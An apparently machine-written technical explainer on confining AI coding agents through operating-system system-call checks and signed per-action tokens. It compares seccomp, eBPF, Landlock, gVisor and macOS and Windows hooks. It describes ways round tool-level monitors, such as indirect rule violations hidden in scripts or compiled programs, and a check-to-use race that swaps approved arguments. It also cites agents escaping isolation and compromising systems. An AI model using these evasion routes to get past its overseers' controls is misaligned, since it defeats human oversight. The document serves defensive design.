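# Gating an AI agent's file writes, process spawns and exec calls in the operating system with signed action tokens

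## Why an agent's actions are checked at the system call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Many agents can edit files and run commands on their host computer, usually with all the permissions of the person who started them. A check in the operating system can limit the changes such an agent makes. Each time the agent, or any program it has started, tries to write a file or launch another program, the operating system holds the attempt until it finds a signed record that authorises that exact action. This record is called an *action token* and is unrelated to the text tokens that language models process.

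The scheme combines operating system checks that block operations a policy forbids with signed tickets that let one computer act on another's decision. Both techniques are long established, but engineers have mostly built them separately for AI agents.

### From a command to the system calls

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that runs when a user tells a coding agent, for example, to "edit a configuration file and run the tests". The agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's message, stored context and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text in a fixed structure. The runtime extracts a tool name and arguments from that text, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that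 it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit. The model only produces text, and the runtime carries out any disk access.

Suppose the model uses the shell tool to run a single command line that changes a value in `settings.toml` and then starts the test runner. The shell depends on the *kernel*, the privileged core of the operating system, to alter the file and create the process. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, without direct access to the disk, the network card or another program's memory. Only the kernel runs without these restrictions. A program makes a *system call* to request something from the kernel, such as opening a file or starting a program. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programmers rarely make system calls directly and instead call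 a library function, which copies the arguments into the processor's registers, makes the system call and returns the result or an error.

On Linux the agent's single command line turns into roughly these calls:

| Step | Main system calls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The shell starts `sed`, a text-editing program | `clone`, `execve` | A copy of the shell appears, then replaces itself with `sed` |
| `sed` changes the setting | `openat`, `read`, `write`, `rename` | A new version of the file takes over the old one's name |
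| The shell starts the test runner | `clone`, `execve` | A second new program runs |
| The tests run | `openat`, `write`, `clone`, `execve`, perhaps `connect` | Cache files, helper programs, perhaps a connection to a test database |

Reading the command line is enough to predict the calls that start `sed` and the test runner. But what the tests do depends on code in the repository, some of which the agent may have just written.

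An agent's effects on the machine pass through the system call interface, however the agent arrives at its plan. *ClawLess* (2026) proposes a security model for agents that builds on this. Agents still need system calls for files, network traffic and processes, and the interface has changed little in years, so a policy can attach to it. A person thinks of "writing a file" as one permission, but the kernel offers several calls that do nearly the same thing. The Linux manual lists `open`, `openat`, `openat2` and `creat`, along with three versions of `rename`, and a rule against writes outside the project has to cover all of them. Some effects also have no call of their own. Pirch and colleagues note that almost every attempt to read stored data goes through `read`, except memory mapping, which makes a file's contents appear in the program's own memory.

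### What a check on the tool call misses

Many products check earlier, when the agent names a tool and its arguments. The command is still readable text at that point, and the check needs no special privileges.

The team behind Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for servers and containers, introduced Prempti on 12 May 2026, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Before each of an agent's tool calls, a hook fires and an interceptor passes the call to Falco's rule engine, which allows it, denies it or asks the user. Grasso explains in *Introducing Prempti* that Prempti intercepts tool calls as the agent declares them, but not the system calls that follow. If an agent writes a malicious C program, compiles it and runs it, Falco receives the text of the compile command and then `./main`, but no record of what `main` does to the machine. Grasso adds that Prempti is not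 a sandbox and recommends Falco's kernel instrumentation to anyone who needs to observe system calls.

The same gap exists in harmless work. "Run the tests" accurately describes the command in the example but leaves out nearly everything the tests do. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that once a tool passes control to a subprocess, the application can neither observe nor restrain what runs. Coding agents pass control to subprocesses constantly, because their job is to write and execute code.

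In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three defences that work at the level of tool calls with their own system, ActPlane, which checks events inside the Linux kernel. They took 38 rules, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing, from the instruction files of real software projects, and had a coding agent generate five traces for each rule. Two traces complied, and the other three broke the rule in different ways: directly in a tool call, inside a script the agent had written earlier, or in an auxiliary file behind a harmless-looking command. The tool-level defences (a language model that reviews each call, pattern-matching rules, and a system that tracks information flow between tools) detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations. ActPlane detected 77.2%.

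Zheng and colleagues designed this benchmark to test indirect paths, and two of every three violations took one. A defence that caught only the direct violations, and all of them, would have scored 33%, so the tool-level figures are close to what the test's design predicts. They don't measure how often real agents break rules indirectly. The breakdown by path is more useful because it shows that the tool-level systems performed about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones. ActPlane's misses came largely from rules that were too narrow, and its detection rate rose to 94.7% after a second agent revised those rules once.

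The kernel-level check also added little overhead. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent activity by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. It slowed a full build of the Linux kernel, a much heavier workload, by at most 8.4% with 100 rules loaded. No rules fired in those runs and there were no signatures to verify, so a token scheme would add more overhead.

Some products, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, already check actions both in the agent's own process and in the operating system. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that users can define which files and network domains shell commands may access, and that the operating system enforces these limits for each command and its child processes. According to University of Vermont guidance updated in August 2026, Claude Code evaluates permission rules within its own process before a tool runs, and the operating-system sandbox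 does not govern its built-in tool for reading files. To cover every action, a system-call check therefore has to apply to the agent's own process as well as the commands it starts.

Moving the check down to the kernel loses information about what an action means, because a system call carries a path, a few flags and some bytes, but nothing about the task. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to a network firewall that filters packets but cannot recognise a malicious database query inside them. If an agent writes a file whose content derives from a poisoned entry in its memory, the system call is ordinary. ActPlane showed this limitation on a second benchmark, where it stopped 78 of the 106 workplace and personal-assistant tasks on which an unprotected agent behaved unsafely. In the other 28, the harm lay in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or in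 a change inside a separate service that ActPlane's hooks did not cover. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that where a system enforces its rules determines which operations are visible and which effects it can block.

A token is useful because a component with access to the user's request and the project can decide whether an action is appropriate, and the kernel can then make sure that the action taken is the one that component approved.

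### The reference monitor

The argument for putting a check beneath the programs it restrains is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Anderson's panel was mainly concerned about a legitimate user who could write and run arbitrary programs, and it concluded that the defence had to lie in whatever controlled the execution of those programs. An agent with a shell closely resembles that user because it can also write and run arbitrary programs.

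The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements and gave a reason for each:

- The system must always invoke the mechanism. If it suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
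- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. A program that can alter it can make its verdicts worthless.
- The mechanism must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied the test to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. The US government's current catalogue of security controls repeats the three requirements almost word for word, in the entry reproduced on CSF Tools' *AC-25* page.

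A check on tool calls fails the first requirement when a child process acts on its own. Many agents also have trouble meeting the second. Pirch and colleagues found that four popular agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) all enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles untrusted input. Zou and colleagues similarly observe that the policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shares a process with the agents it governs.

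A check at the system call does better on both counts, because the processor keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel. Size remains the weak point, because Linux is far larger than GCOS III was. A designer can keep the added check short, but it still relies on the kernel around it.

### The four roles and the threat model

The scheme has four parts. The *agent* is the model, its runtime and every process descended from them. The *issuer* is a trusted component that decides whether an action is allowed and, if so, signs a token for it. The *action token* authorises one stated action, or a narrow set of actions, by one agent for a limited time. The *enforcement point* is where the operating system holds a system call, checks for a valid token and allows or refuses the call.

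In the running example, the agent's runtime requests permission from the issuer to replace `settings.toml` and to start the test runner. The issuer checks both requests against its policy and signs a token for each. When `sed` tries to replace the file, the enforcement point finds the matching token and allows the call. If a test then tries to write to the user's SSH directory, which holds login keys for other machines, no token matches and the write fails, whatever the command line looked like.

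A plain allow-list could also refuse that write, but the enforcement point can rely on the list only if it is stored where the agent cannot change it. With a signature, the issuer can decide in another process or on another machine and have the agent carry the result, because verification fails if the result is altered on the way.

Tokens also suit decisions about individual calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a general rule that an agent may call an interface from a decision that a particular call is authorised for this task and this user. According to the paper, the access systems in Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds cover the general rule but not the decision about a particular call. A token can record that decision if the issuer knows enough about the task to make it. For a scratch directory that the agent may always write to, an allow-list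 is enough and is simpler.

None of the systems described so far fully combines signed authorisation for each action with enforcement at the system call. Prempti, Claude Code's sandbox and ActPlane can hold or refuse actions, but they don't use a signed token for each one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Intent-Governed Access Control, which turns a trusted request into a short-lived certificate and checks proposed tool calls before they run. It gives no authority to the model or its planner. AgentKernel comes closest to combining the two, with cryptographic credentials for identity and delegation and enforcement at the system call, but it is a proposed architecture, and its credentials mainly establish who is acting and on whose behalf.

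The threat model covers an agent that makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong directory. It also covers an attacker who steers the agent through text planted in a repository, a pull request or a tool's output. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*, and NVIDIA regards it as the primary threat to coding agents. The agent may also act as an adversary itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) does not assume that the AI model behaves well, and requires the protection to hold whatever the cause of a forbidden action. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. The threat model also treats the AI model as a possible attacker of the trusted components, so an issuer has to withstand hostile requests just as a kernel has to withstand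 arbitrary system calls from a hostile process.

The scheme assumes that the kernel, the issuer with its signing key, and the enforcement point work correctly and that the agent cannot modify them. The check must be in place before the agent starts, because any process that runs before then runs without it. ActPlane follows this order by having a privileged process load the kernel engine and the binding rules before the agent starts. As in ActPlane, the threat model excludes an attacker who takes over the kernel. It also excludes bad decisions by the issuer. If the issuer signs a token for a harmful write, the enforcement point will let that write through.

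## Where the operating system can stop a call

Linux can refuse a system call at several points between the program's request and the kernel's action, and the kernel has more information about the call at each later point. When `sed` opens `settings.toml`, the kernel starts with a call number and a few values in the processor's registers. It then reads the file's path from the program's memory and follows that path through the directories to its own record of the file. An early check can cover every call with little overhead, while a late check can take account of the file that the kernel is about to change.

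A token scheme must hold a call while software looks for a matching token, then ensure that the kernel does what the token describes. Of the four Linux mechanisms below, only user notification can hold a call while an ordinary program examines a token, but it is also the most exposed to arguments changing after the check.

### The seccomp filter

*Seccomp* is the Linux facility that filters a process's system calls. A process installs a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at the start of every call the process makes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call number, the argument values and some metadata, including the processor architecture. One machine may support several calling conventions that number system calls differently, so a filter that ignores the architecture can apply its rule to the wrong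 call.

The filter can read only the argument values held in registers. When `sed` calls `openat`, one register holds flags that indicate reading or writing, and another holds the memory address where the path begins. The filter can test the flags but cannot read the path stored at that address. It can therefore refuse every attempt to open a file for writing, but it cannot refuse writes to the SSH directory while allowing writes to `settings.toml`. The filter can check even less of some newer calls, such as `clone3`, which creates processes and keeps its flags in memory too.

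The filter runs before the kernel executes the call and can kill the process, return an error, allow the call or pass it to another program. If a process has several filters, the kernel takes whichever of their actions ranks highest in a fixed order, with killing the process at the top and allowing the call at the bottom. A later filter therefore cannot allow a call that an earlier one refused. Child processes inherit the filters.

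Any process can install a filter on itself once it has set `no_new_privs`, a flag that stops it from gaining privileges when it launches a program. Without the flag, it needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, one of the broadest administrator rights in Linux. This requirement prevents an ordinary process from imposing a filter on a more privileged program it starts.

A seccomp filter also keeps no record of earlier calls. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, gives the example of a process that has just opened `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores password hashes. The filter cannot take this into account when it checks the next call, and for the same reason it cannot look up a token. In a token scheme, the filter refuses calls the agent never needs, allows harmless ones and sends the rest to a component that can examine them.

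### Seccomp user notification

A filter can send a call to a *supervisor*, a trusted process outside the sandbox. This mode is called *user notification*. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the exchange, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The process that will run the agent's code installs a filter and receives a *file descriptor*, a number that a process uses to refer to something it has open. The supervisor obtains a copy of the descriptor and listens on it.
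2. When the filter selects a call, the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without executing the call. It sends the supervisor the thread's ID, the call number, the register values and an identifier for this request.
3. The supervisor reads the caller's memory through the `/proc` file system and finds the path that the filter could not read.
4. The supervisor replies. It can return an error, return a success value in place of the real call, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

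A token check is easier to implement here than at the other Linux points. The supervisor is an ordinary program, so while the caller waits, it can use a standard cryptography library, read a token from a file or a socket, and contact the issuer if it finds none. If the supervisor exits, later calls that need its answer fail with a "function not implemented" error, so a crash blocks those calls instead of letting them run unchecked.

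A signal can abort a call while it waits for the supervisor's decision. The thread then moves on and may reuse the memory that held the path, so the supervisor must confirm that the request is still live after each read and before it uses what it read. If the kernel restarts the interrupted call, the supervisor receives a second notification. A supervisor that had already marked a single-use token as used would then refuse a legitimate retry. One filter option reduces this problem by making the caller ignore non-fatal signals from the time the supervisor receives the notification until it replies.

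### The check-to-use race

The "continue" reply causes the most serious problem. Suppose a process calls `openat` with the address of the text `settings.toml`. The supervisor reads the text, finds a matching token and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the path again from the same address. The calling thread is asleep, but another thread in the process, or another process that shares the memory, could change the text between the two reads. The kernel would then open a file that the supervisor did not approve.

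This flaw is a *check-to-use race*. The token's signature does not prevent it, because the token was valid for the text the supervisor read. Program launches have the same weakness because `execve` takes its argument list as pointers into the caller's memory.

For this reason the Linux man-pages state that user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". A supervisor can safely reply "continue" only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block the call after a dangerous change to its arguments. The Linux kernel documentation adds that a newer option for restarting interrupted calls does not snapshot the arguments or prevent the race.

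The same path can also come to refer to a different object, because another process may redirect one of the directories or links along it after the check. *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, a 2002 conference paper by Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, describes the general problem, in which a different object replaces the authorised one because the kernel does not necessarily use the object that the outer check examined.

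One remedy is for the supervisor to perform the action itself. It copies the path into its own memory, checks the copy and opens the file. It then places the open file in the caller's descriptor table, and the caller's `openat` returns as if it had succeeded normally. The kernel never rereads the path from the caller's memory. The supervisor can also inspect the opened file before handing it over, which deals with redirected paths. Linux has supported this transfer since version 5.9, and since version 5.14 the supervisor can install the descriptor and send its reply in one step.

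*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies this remedy to network connections in a Linux sandbox for code that AI agents run. When a confined program calls `connect`, the sandbox's supervisor duplicates the program's socket, its endpoint for network traffic. The supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy against a list of allowed destinations and uses the same copy to make the connection.

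This remedy gives the supervisor more responsibility. It has to resolve relative paths from the caller's current directory. The kernel also checks the supervisor's permissions instead of the caller's, so a carelessly written supervisor could open a file for a program that has no right to it. Some calls can't be made on the caller's behalf at all. `execve`, for example, replaces the program inside the process that calls it, so Sandlock freezes every task that could change the caller's memory and then lets the original call continue.

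The other remedy is to make the decision inside the kernel, after the kernel has turned the path into a file.

### LSM hooks and eBPF programs

The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework calls security code at points throughout the kernel, just before sensitive operations. These points are called *LSM hooks*. When a program opens a file, hooks run as the kernel searches each directory, follows any link and opens the file. The last check uses the kernel's own record of the file, called an *inode*, which exists independently of the file's names. The program cannot rewrite that record, and the kernel then uses the same one to open the file.

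Jaeger and colleagues gave this as a main reason for putting hooks inside the kernel, when the framework was still a proposed addition to Linux. They also noted that hooks inside the kernel avoid translating a path into a file twice, once for a check at the system call boundary and again when the kernel handles the call.

Covering every access with hooks is difficult. Every request from a program passes through the system call interface, but there is no comparable checkpoint deeper in the kernel. Any kernel function may touch sensitive data, so developers need a hook on every route to it. The version of the framework that Jaeger and colleagues examined had 216 hooks. Their analysis of running kernels found five significant anomalies in hook placement, and developers confirmed and fixed four of them as bugs. A separate analysis of the source code found one more exploitable error, a check-to-use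 race in which the kernel checked one file record and then fetched the record again before using it.

These bugs date from the framework's early development and are not evidence of how many exist today. But the same kind of bug can still appear, because any kernel change can open a route that bypasses an existing hook. A token scheme built on LSM hooks can only check the calls those hooks cover.

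Security modules were traditionally part of the kernel's own code. *eBPF* lets a running kernel load small programs and attach them to hooks. Before a program runs, the kernel's verifier checks that it will finish and use memory safely. A program on an LSM hook normally returns zero to allow an operation and an error value to refuse it. The sample program in *LSM BPF Programs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, runs when a process tries to change the protection on an area of memory. It returns a "not permitted" error if that area belongs to the heap, where programs keep much of their working data.

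An administrator can also attach such a program to one control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together. An agent and its child processes would fit naturally into one. The eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* states that return values have the opposite meaning for programs attached this way, so zero refuses the call and one allows it. A developer who moves a working check from the whole system to a single group has to reverse its return values.

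Unlike seccomp filters, eBPF programs can keep state between calls in shared tables called *maps*. Galletta's system, BPFence, uses them to enforce rules about sequences of actions. In one example policy, if a process reads an SSH private key, connects to port 22 (the usual port for remote logins) and then tries to launch a program, BPFence blocks the launch and kills the process. The policy checks for the whole sequence because each step is common in legitimate software.

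A token scheme could use maps in a similar way. A trusted process would verify a token's signature and record the approved file and operation in a map, and the hook would refuse any operation without a matching entry. The entry has to exist before the call arrives, because the hook's program must finish promptly and cannot wait for an issuer or a person to decide. BPFence has no tokens, but it provides the interception part of the scheme, using rules that an operator writes in advance.

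Wang and Zheng note that loading eBPF programs onto LSM hooks generally requires root or the `CAP_BPF` capability. An administrator can grant this access on a managed machine, but a developer's own account often lacks it. Runtime overhead can be low, as it was for ActPlane, because the check involves no second process.

### Landlock

Landlock is a security module that lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights (Salaün, 2026). Each rule lists the actions that the process may perform on a resource, such as reading and executing files anywhere under `/usr`. The process applies a set of these rules to itself, and any child processes it creates afterwards inherit them. No process can remove the rules, but each can add further sets, up to a limit of 16. An action goes ahead only if every set and the system's ordinary permissions allow it.

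In the running example, Landlock could give the agent read access to `/usr` and full access to the project directory. The kernel would then block a test from writing to the SSH directory, without a supervisor or a token. Rewriting the path in memory would not bypass this, because Landlock applies its rules to the file system location the kernel reached.

Landlock cannot replace a token because its rules can only become tighter. If an issuer approves one write outside the project, Landlock cannot permit that write and then forbid the next. It also checks write access when a process opens a file, not at each later `write`, so files that were already open when the rules took effect remain usable. Landlock still cannot restrict several kinds of change, including changes to a file's permissions with `chmod` and to its owner with `chown`.

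Later versions of Landlock cover more actions than early ones, which could not, for example, stop a process from truncating a file. Salaün advises application developers to use whatever protection the running kernel offers, since partial confinement is better than none. Sandlock, by contrast, refuses to start unless the kernel supports at least version 6 of the Landlock interface, which requires Linux 6.12 or later. This is safer for an enforcement point, because if the kernel silently dropped a rule, the operator would keep relying on protection that did not exist.

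A supervisor running outside Landlock's restrictions can make exceptions to them by opening a file that the agent cannot and passing the agent the descriptor. According to Salaün, an open file keeps the rights it had at opening even when it moves between processes. A token could therefore authorise access to one file outside the permitted directories. But if the supervisor opens the wrong file and passes it on, Landlock will not stop the agent from using it.

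### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock combines these mechanisms according to when each decision can be made. Landlock enforces fixed rules on directories, TCP ports and contact between processes. A seccomp filter refuses calls that Landlock does not cover and that confined code should never make. The supervisor receives only the calls whose outcome depends on run-time values, such as connecting to a named host or launching a program. If no mechanism can decide whether to allow a call without a race, Sandlock refuses it.

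Sandlock first creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and then the filter. The child launches the untrusted program only after the parent has attached the supervisor, so the supervisor is listening before any untrusted code runs. None of these steps requires root.

The application that runs the agent can also give the supervisor a function to consult while holding calls such as `execve`, `connect` and `openat`. The function can allow a call, refuse it, flag it for review or tighten the rules for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng describe a package installation, which needs the network, followed by tests, which don't. A fixed set of rules would either block the installation or leave the tests with network access they don't need, but the function can withdraw access when the test runner launches.

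A token check would fit in this function, but Sandlock has no tokens, and the function doesn't receive file paths. Wang and Zheng left them out to avoid the check-to-use race, and they leave all decisions about paths to Landlock. The function can detect that a program is trying to open a file, but not which file, so it has nothing to compare with a token for `settings.toml`. Sandlock's supervisor does process paths in another feature, which captures file writes for later commit. A developer could build on that to add tokens.

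Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a modest machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U and 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs, starting the trivial program `/bin/echo` in Sandlock took a median of about 5 ms longer than starting it without a sandbox. Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. This difference matters for agents because they may start dozens of short commands a minute.

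For sustained work they used Redis, an in-memory database, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. These are the medians of five runs:

| Measure | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| 99th-percentile response time | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

The differences in throughput are within the variation between runs, which shows that Landlock and a seccomp filter add very little overhead. Sandlock ran this test with its default fixed rules, so the supervisor did almost nothing once Redis was running. The test therefore does not measure the overhead of stopping each call for a decision.

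Another of their tests comes closer to that. Two confined programs exchanged a 256-byte message and reply, and the supervisor handled every send. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, and the 99th percentile from 33 to 114. Finding and verifying a token would add more time. A delay of this size on one call would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. But if each held call added 35 microseconds, a build that triggered 100,000 of them would take 3.5 seconds longer, which is a good reason to leave routine operations to fixed rules.

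Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its rules, including writes outside the permitted directories and connections to unlisted hosts. All ten gave the expected result. They were simple requests with a known right answer, so they confirm that the rules work as configured but are little evidence of how well Sandlock would resist a determined attacker.

### Tracepoints and user-space kernels

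eBPF programs can also attach to *tracepoints*, which are fixed places in the kernel's code for collecting data, and to *kprobes*, which do a similar job for kernel functions chosen at run time. Neither gives the program a way to refuse through its return value. At an LSM hook, the kernel waits for the program's answer and abandons the operation if it receives an error. At an ordinary tracepoint, the kernel runs the program and then carries on.

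Galletta calls events at LSM hooks *controllable* and events at tracepoints and kprobes *observable*. BPFence's compiler rejects a policy that calls for blocking an event that is only observable. Otherwise, an operator could easily write what looks like a blocking rule and get an alert after the damage.

*ClawLess* attaches its eBPF programs to a tracepoint that fires on entry to each system call. One program reads the call number and passes control to a handler for that call, which compares the arguments with the policy. Operators can replace a handler while the system is running. The tracepoint fires before the kernel carries out the call, but stopping the call requires a further mechanism. The sample handler for `read` looks up the file's path and calls a checking function, but the paper doesn't explain how a failed check leads to a refusal. It also reports no performance measurements.

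The other part of ClawLess is a *user-space kernel*, a program that runs as an ordinary process and carries out system calls for the software inside it. ClawLess uses gVisor, Google's implementation. When the agent opens a file, gVisor handles the request and uses the host's kernel only for what it cannot do itself. This resembles a supervisor that performs actions from its own copy of the arguments, but it covers most system calls. If a token check were added to gVisor, gVisor could therefore check its copy of a request and then carry out that same copy. ClawLess enforces policies but has no signed tokens, so it too provides only the interception that a token-based gate needs.

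A user-space kernel also protects the host, because the agent has less direct contact with the large Linux kernel. *ClawLess* counts 37 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, against one for containers with a user-space kernel. Such counts also depend on how many people use a product and look for flaws in it, so they are weak evidence about relative safety. Wang and Zheng describe drawbacks of user-space kernels, namely reduced compatibility and slower system calls for build tools. They list a start-up time of about 200 ms for gVisor against 6 ms for Sandlock.

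### macOS and Windows

On macOS, security products use Apple's Endpoint Security framework. A program with root privileges and an entitlement (a special permission from Apple) can subscribe to events. For an *authorisation event*, such as opening or renaming a file or launching a program, macOS holds the operation until the subscriber allows or denies it. A *notification event* only reports what happened.

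As with Linux user notification, a process outside the kernel makes the decision. But macOS has already located the file and identifies it in the message, so the subscriber doesn't have to read a path from the caller's memory. The subscriber is notified of individual writes and forks but can't block them, so a token scheme would have to act when a program opens a file for writing or launches another program. Each authorisation event has a deadline, and macOS terminates a subscriber that misses it, which leaves little time to ask a person for approval.

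Windows places the corresponding checks in kernel drivers. A *minifilter* is a driver with callbacks that run before file operations such as opening, writing and renaming. A callback can end an operation with an "access denied" error before the file system receives it. A driver can also register a process-creation callback, which can block a program launch by setting an error status. A driver can send a request to a service outside the kernel, which could verify a token. The driver still runs with full kernel privileges, so a fault in it can crash the machine.

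The macOS and Windows interfaces, like those on Linux, can intercept calls but have no built-in signed token for each action. The table compares all of these mechanisms as places to check a token.

| Mechanism | Information available | Can it refuse before the effect? | Can it wait for an outside decision? | Privilege needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Call number and register values | Yes | No | None beyond `no_new_privs` | A short filter run on every call |
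| Seccomp user notification | The above, plus the caller's memory | Yes, but "continue" is open to the race | Yes | As for the filter, plus access to the caller's memory | A round trip to the supervisor |
| eBPF program on an LSM hook | The kernel's own object | Yes | No | Usually root or `CAP_BPF` | A short program run at each hook |
| Landlock | The file's place in the directory tree, or a port | Yes | No | None beyond `no_new_privs` | Too small to measure in Sandlock's Redis test |
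| eBPF program on a tracepoint | Call number, arguments and other event data | No, it only observes | No | Administrator rights | A short program run at each event |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The whole request | Yes | Yes, if its developers add this | Can run without root | Slower calls and start-up, some incompatibility |
| macOS Endpoint Security | The file or program that macOS has located | Yes, for authorisation events | Yes, until a deadline | Root and an Apple entitlement | A round trip to the subscriber |
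| Windows driver callbacks | The file operation or new process | Yes | Yes, through a service outside the kernel | A signed kernel driver | A callback for each operation, plus any round trip to the service |

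## What an action token says and how it is signed

Once the operating system pauses a call, the enforcement point needs a description of the approved action precise enough to rule out similar ones. A harmful write to `settings.toml` may differ from the approved one by only a few bytes. The token contains this description, and its signature shows that the issuer approved it.

Several research groups proposed signed tokens for AI agents in 2026. Their designs check the tokens when an agent calls a tool or an outside service, so they cover authorisation but not the interception of system calls. The same fields and signatures would also work at a system call, but the token would have to identify files and their contents more exactly.

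### The fields

The table lists the fields a token needs to let an agent write one known version of `settings.toml` once within 60 seconds. The content field holds a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

| Field | Value in the example | What goes wrong without it |
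|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | `coder-7`, session `4f1a` | Another agent, or a later session of the same agent, can use the token |
| Operation | Replace a file's content | Approval to write the file also covers deleting it |
| Target object | The project's `settings.toml` | The agent can write the approved text over a different file |
| Arguments or content hash | SHA-256 of the new file | The agent can write anything it likes to the approved file |
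| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue | The agent can save the token and use it when circumstances have changed |
| Nonce or use budget | One random value, valid once | The agent can repeat the write until the token expires |
| Policy version | `v12` | The token still works after an administrator withdraws the rule behind it |

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the fields that identify an action from those that limit its use. The user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target identify the action. The executing agent, the session, the task and the versions of the policy and tool description limit who may carry it out and under what conditions. If an agent crashes and repeats its request from a new session, the action and the user's confirmation are unchanged, so the paper's system, CapLease, returns the existing authorisation instead of creating a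 second one.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a token with a further hash, which covers the data the issuer relied on for its decision. If that data changes, the token no longer works. For a write to `settings.toml`, this could be a hash of the old file. Without it, the agent's approved write would erase any edit the user saved during the 60 seconds.

### A token for one file write

Suppose the issuer approves the new version of `settings.toml` at noon. It writes the fields in JSON, a text format for names and values, with the names in alphabetical order and no spaces. The line breaks below are only for readability:

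```
{"agent":"coder-7",
"content_sha256":"C",
"expires":1791374460,
"issued":1791374400,
"nonce":"N",
"operation":"file.replace",
"policy":"v12",
"session":"4f1a",
"target":"/home/ana/project/settings.toml",
"version":1}
```

`C` stands for the 64 hexadecimal digits of the new file's hash, and `N` for 32 random hexadecimal digits. The times count seconds from the start of 1970, and `version` refers to the token format. With `C` and `N` filled in, the token is 301 bytes long. The issuer hashes those bytes and signs the result with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme:

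```
token_bytes = canonical(fields)
digest      = SHA256("action-token-v1:" + token_bytes)
signature   = Ed25519_sign(issuer_private_key, digest)
```

The text in front of the token bytes ties the signature to this purpose. If the issuer also uses its key to sign log entries, for example, nobody can present a signed log entry as a token. The agent receives the token and its 64-byte signature and presents both when it tries to write the file. The enforcement point then runs this check:

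```
check(token_bytes, signature, call):
    digest = SHA256("action-token-v1:" + token_bytes)
    if not Ed25519_verify(issuer_public_key, digest, signature): refuse
    t = parse(token_bytes)
    if canonical(t) != token_bytes or t.version != 1:            refuse
    if (t.agent, t.session) != (call.agent, call.session):       refuse
    if (t.operation, t.target) != (call.operation, call.target): refuse
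    if t.content_sha256 != SHA256(call.content):                 refuse
    if now() < t.issued or now() >= t.expires:                   refuse
    if t.policy != current_policy:                               refuse
    if not record_first_use(t.nonce):                            refuse
    allow
```

Signature verification comes before parsing, so the parser only handles bytes that the issuer signed. The values in `call` must come from what the enforcement point itself observes. The enforcement point identifies the agent from the process that made the call and hashes the same copy of the content that will go into the file. If it relied on the agent's description of the call instead, the agent could describe the approved write and perform a different one.

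The nonce check comes last so that a failed attempt does not use up the token. `record_first_use` must look up the nonce and store it in a single step, or two simultaneous calls with the same token could both succeed.

If the agent adds one line to the approved file, the content hash no longer matches. Under the policy comparison, any change to the policy cancels every outstanding token, but tokens last only 60 seconds, so the agent has to do little more than request a new one.

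### One encoding for each action

The issuer encodes the action when it signs the token, and the enforcement point encodes it again when the call arrives. The two encodings must match exactly. If the same action can be encoded in two ways, the enforcement point refuses legitimate calls, and a rule written for one encoding misses the other. If two different actions share an encoding, a token for either one authorises both.

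*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer between agents and their tools that converts each proposed action to a *canonical form*, a single standard representation. The layer discards the agent's stated reasons, fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and sorts the fields. It then hashes the canonical form, which covers the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, extent of the possible effects and context.

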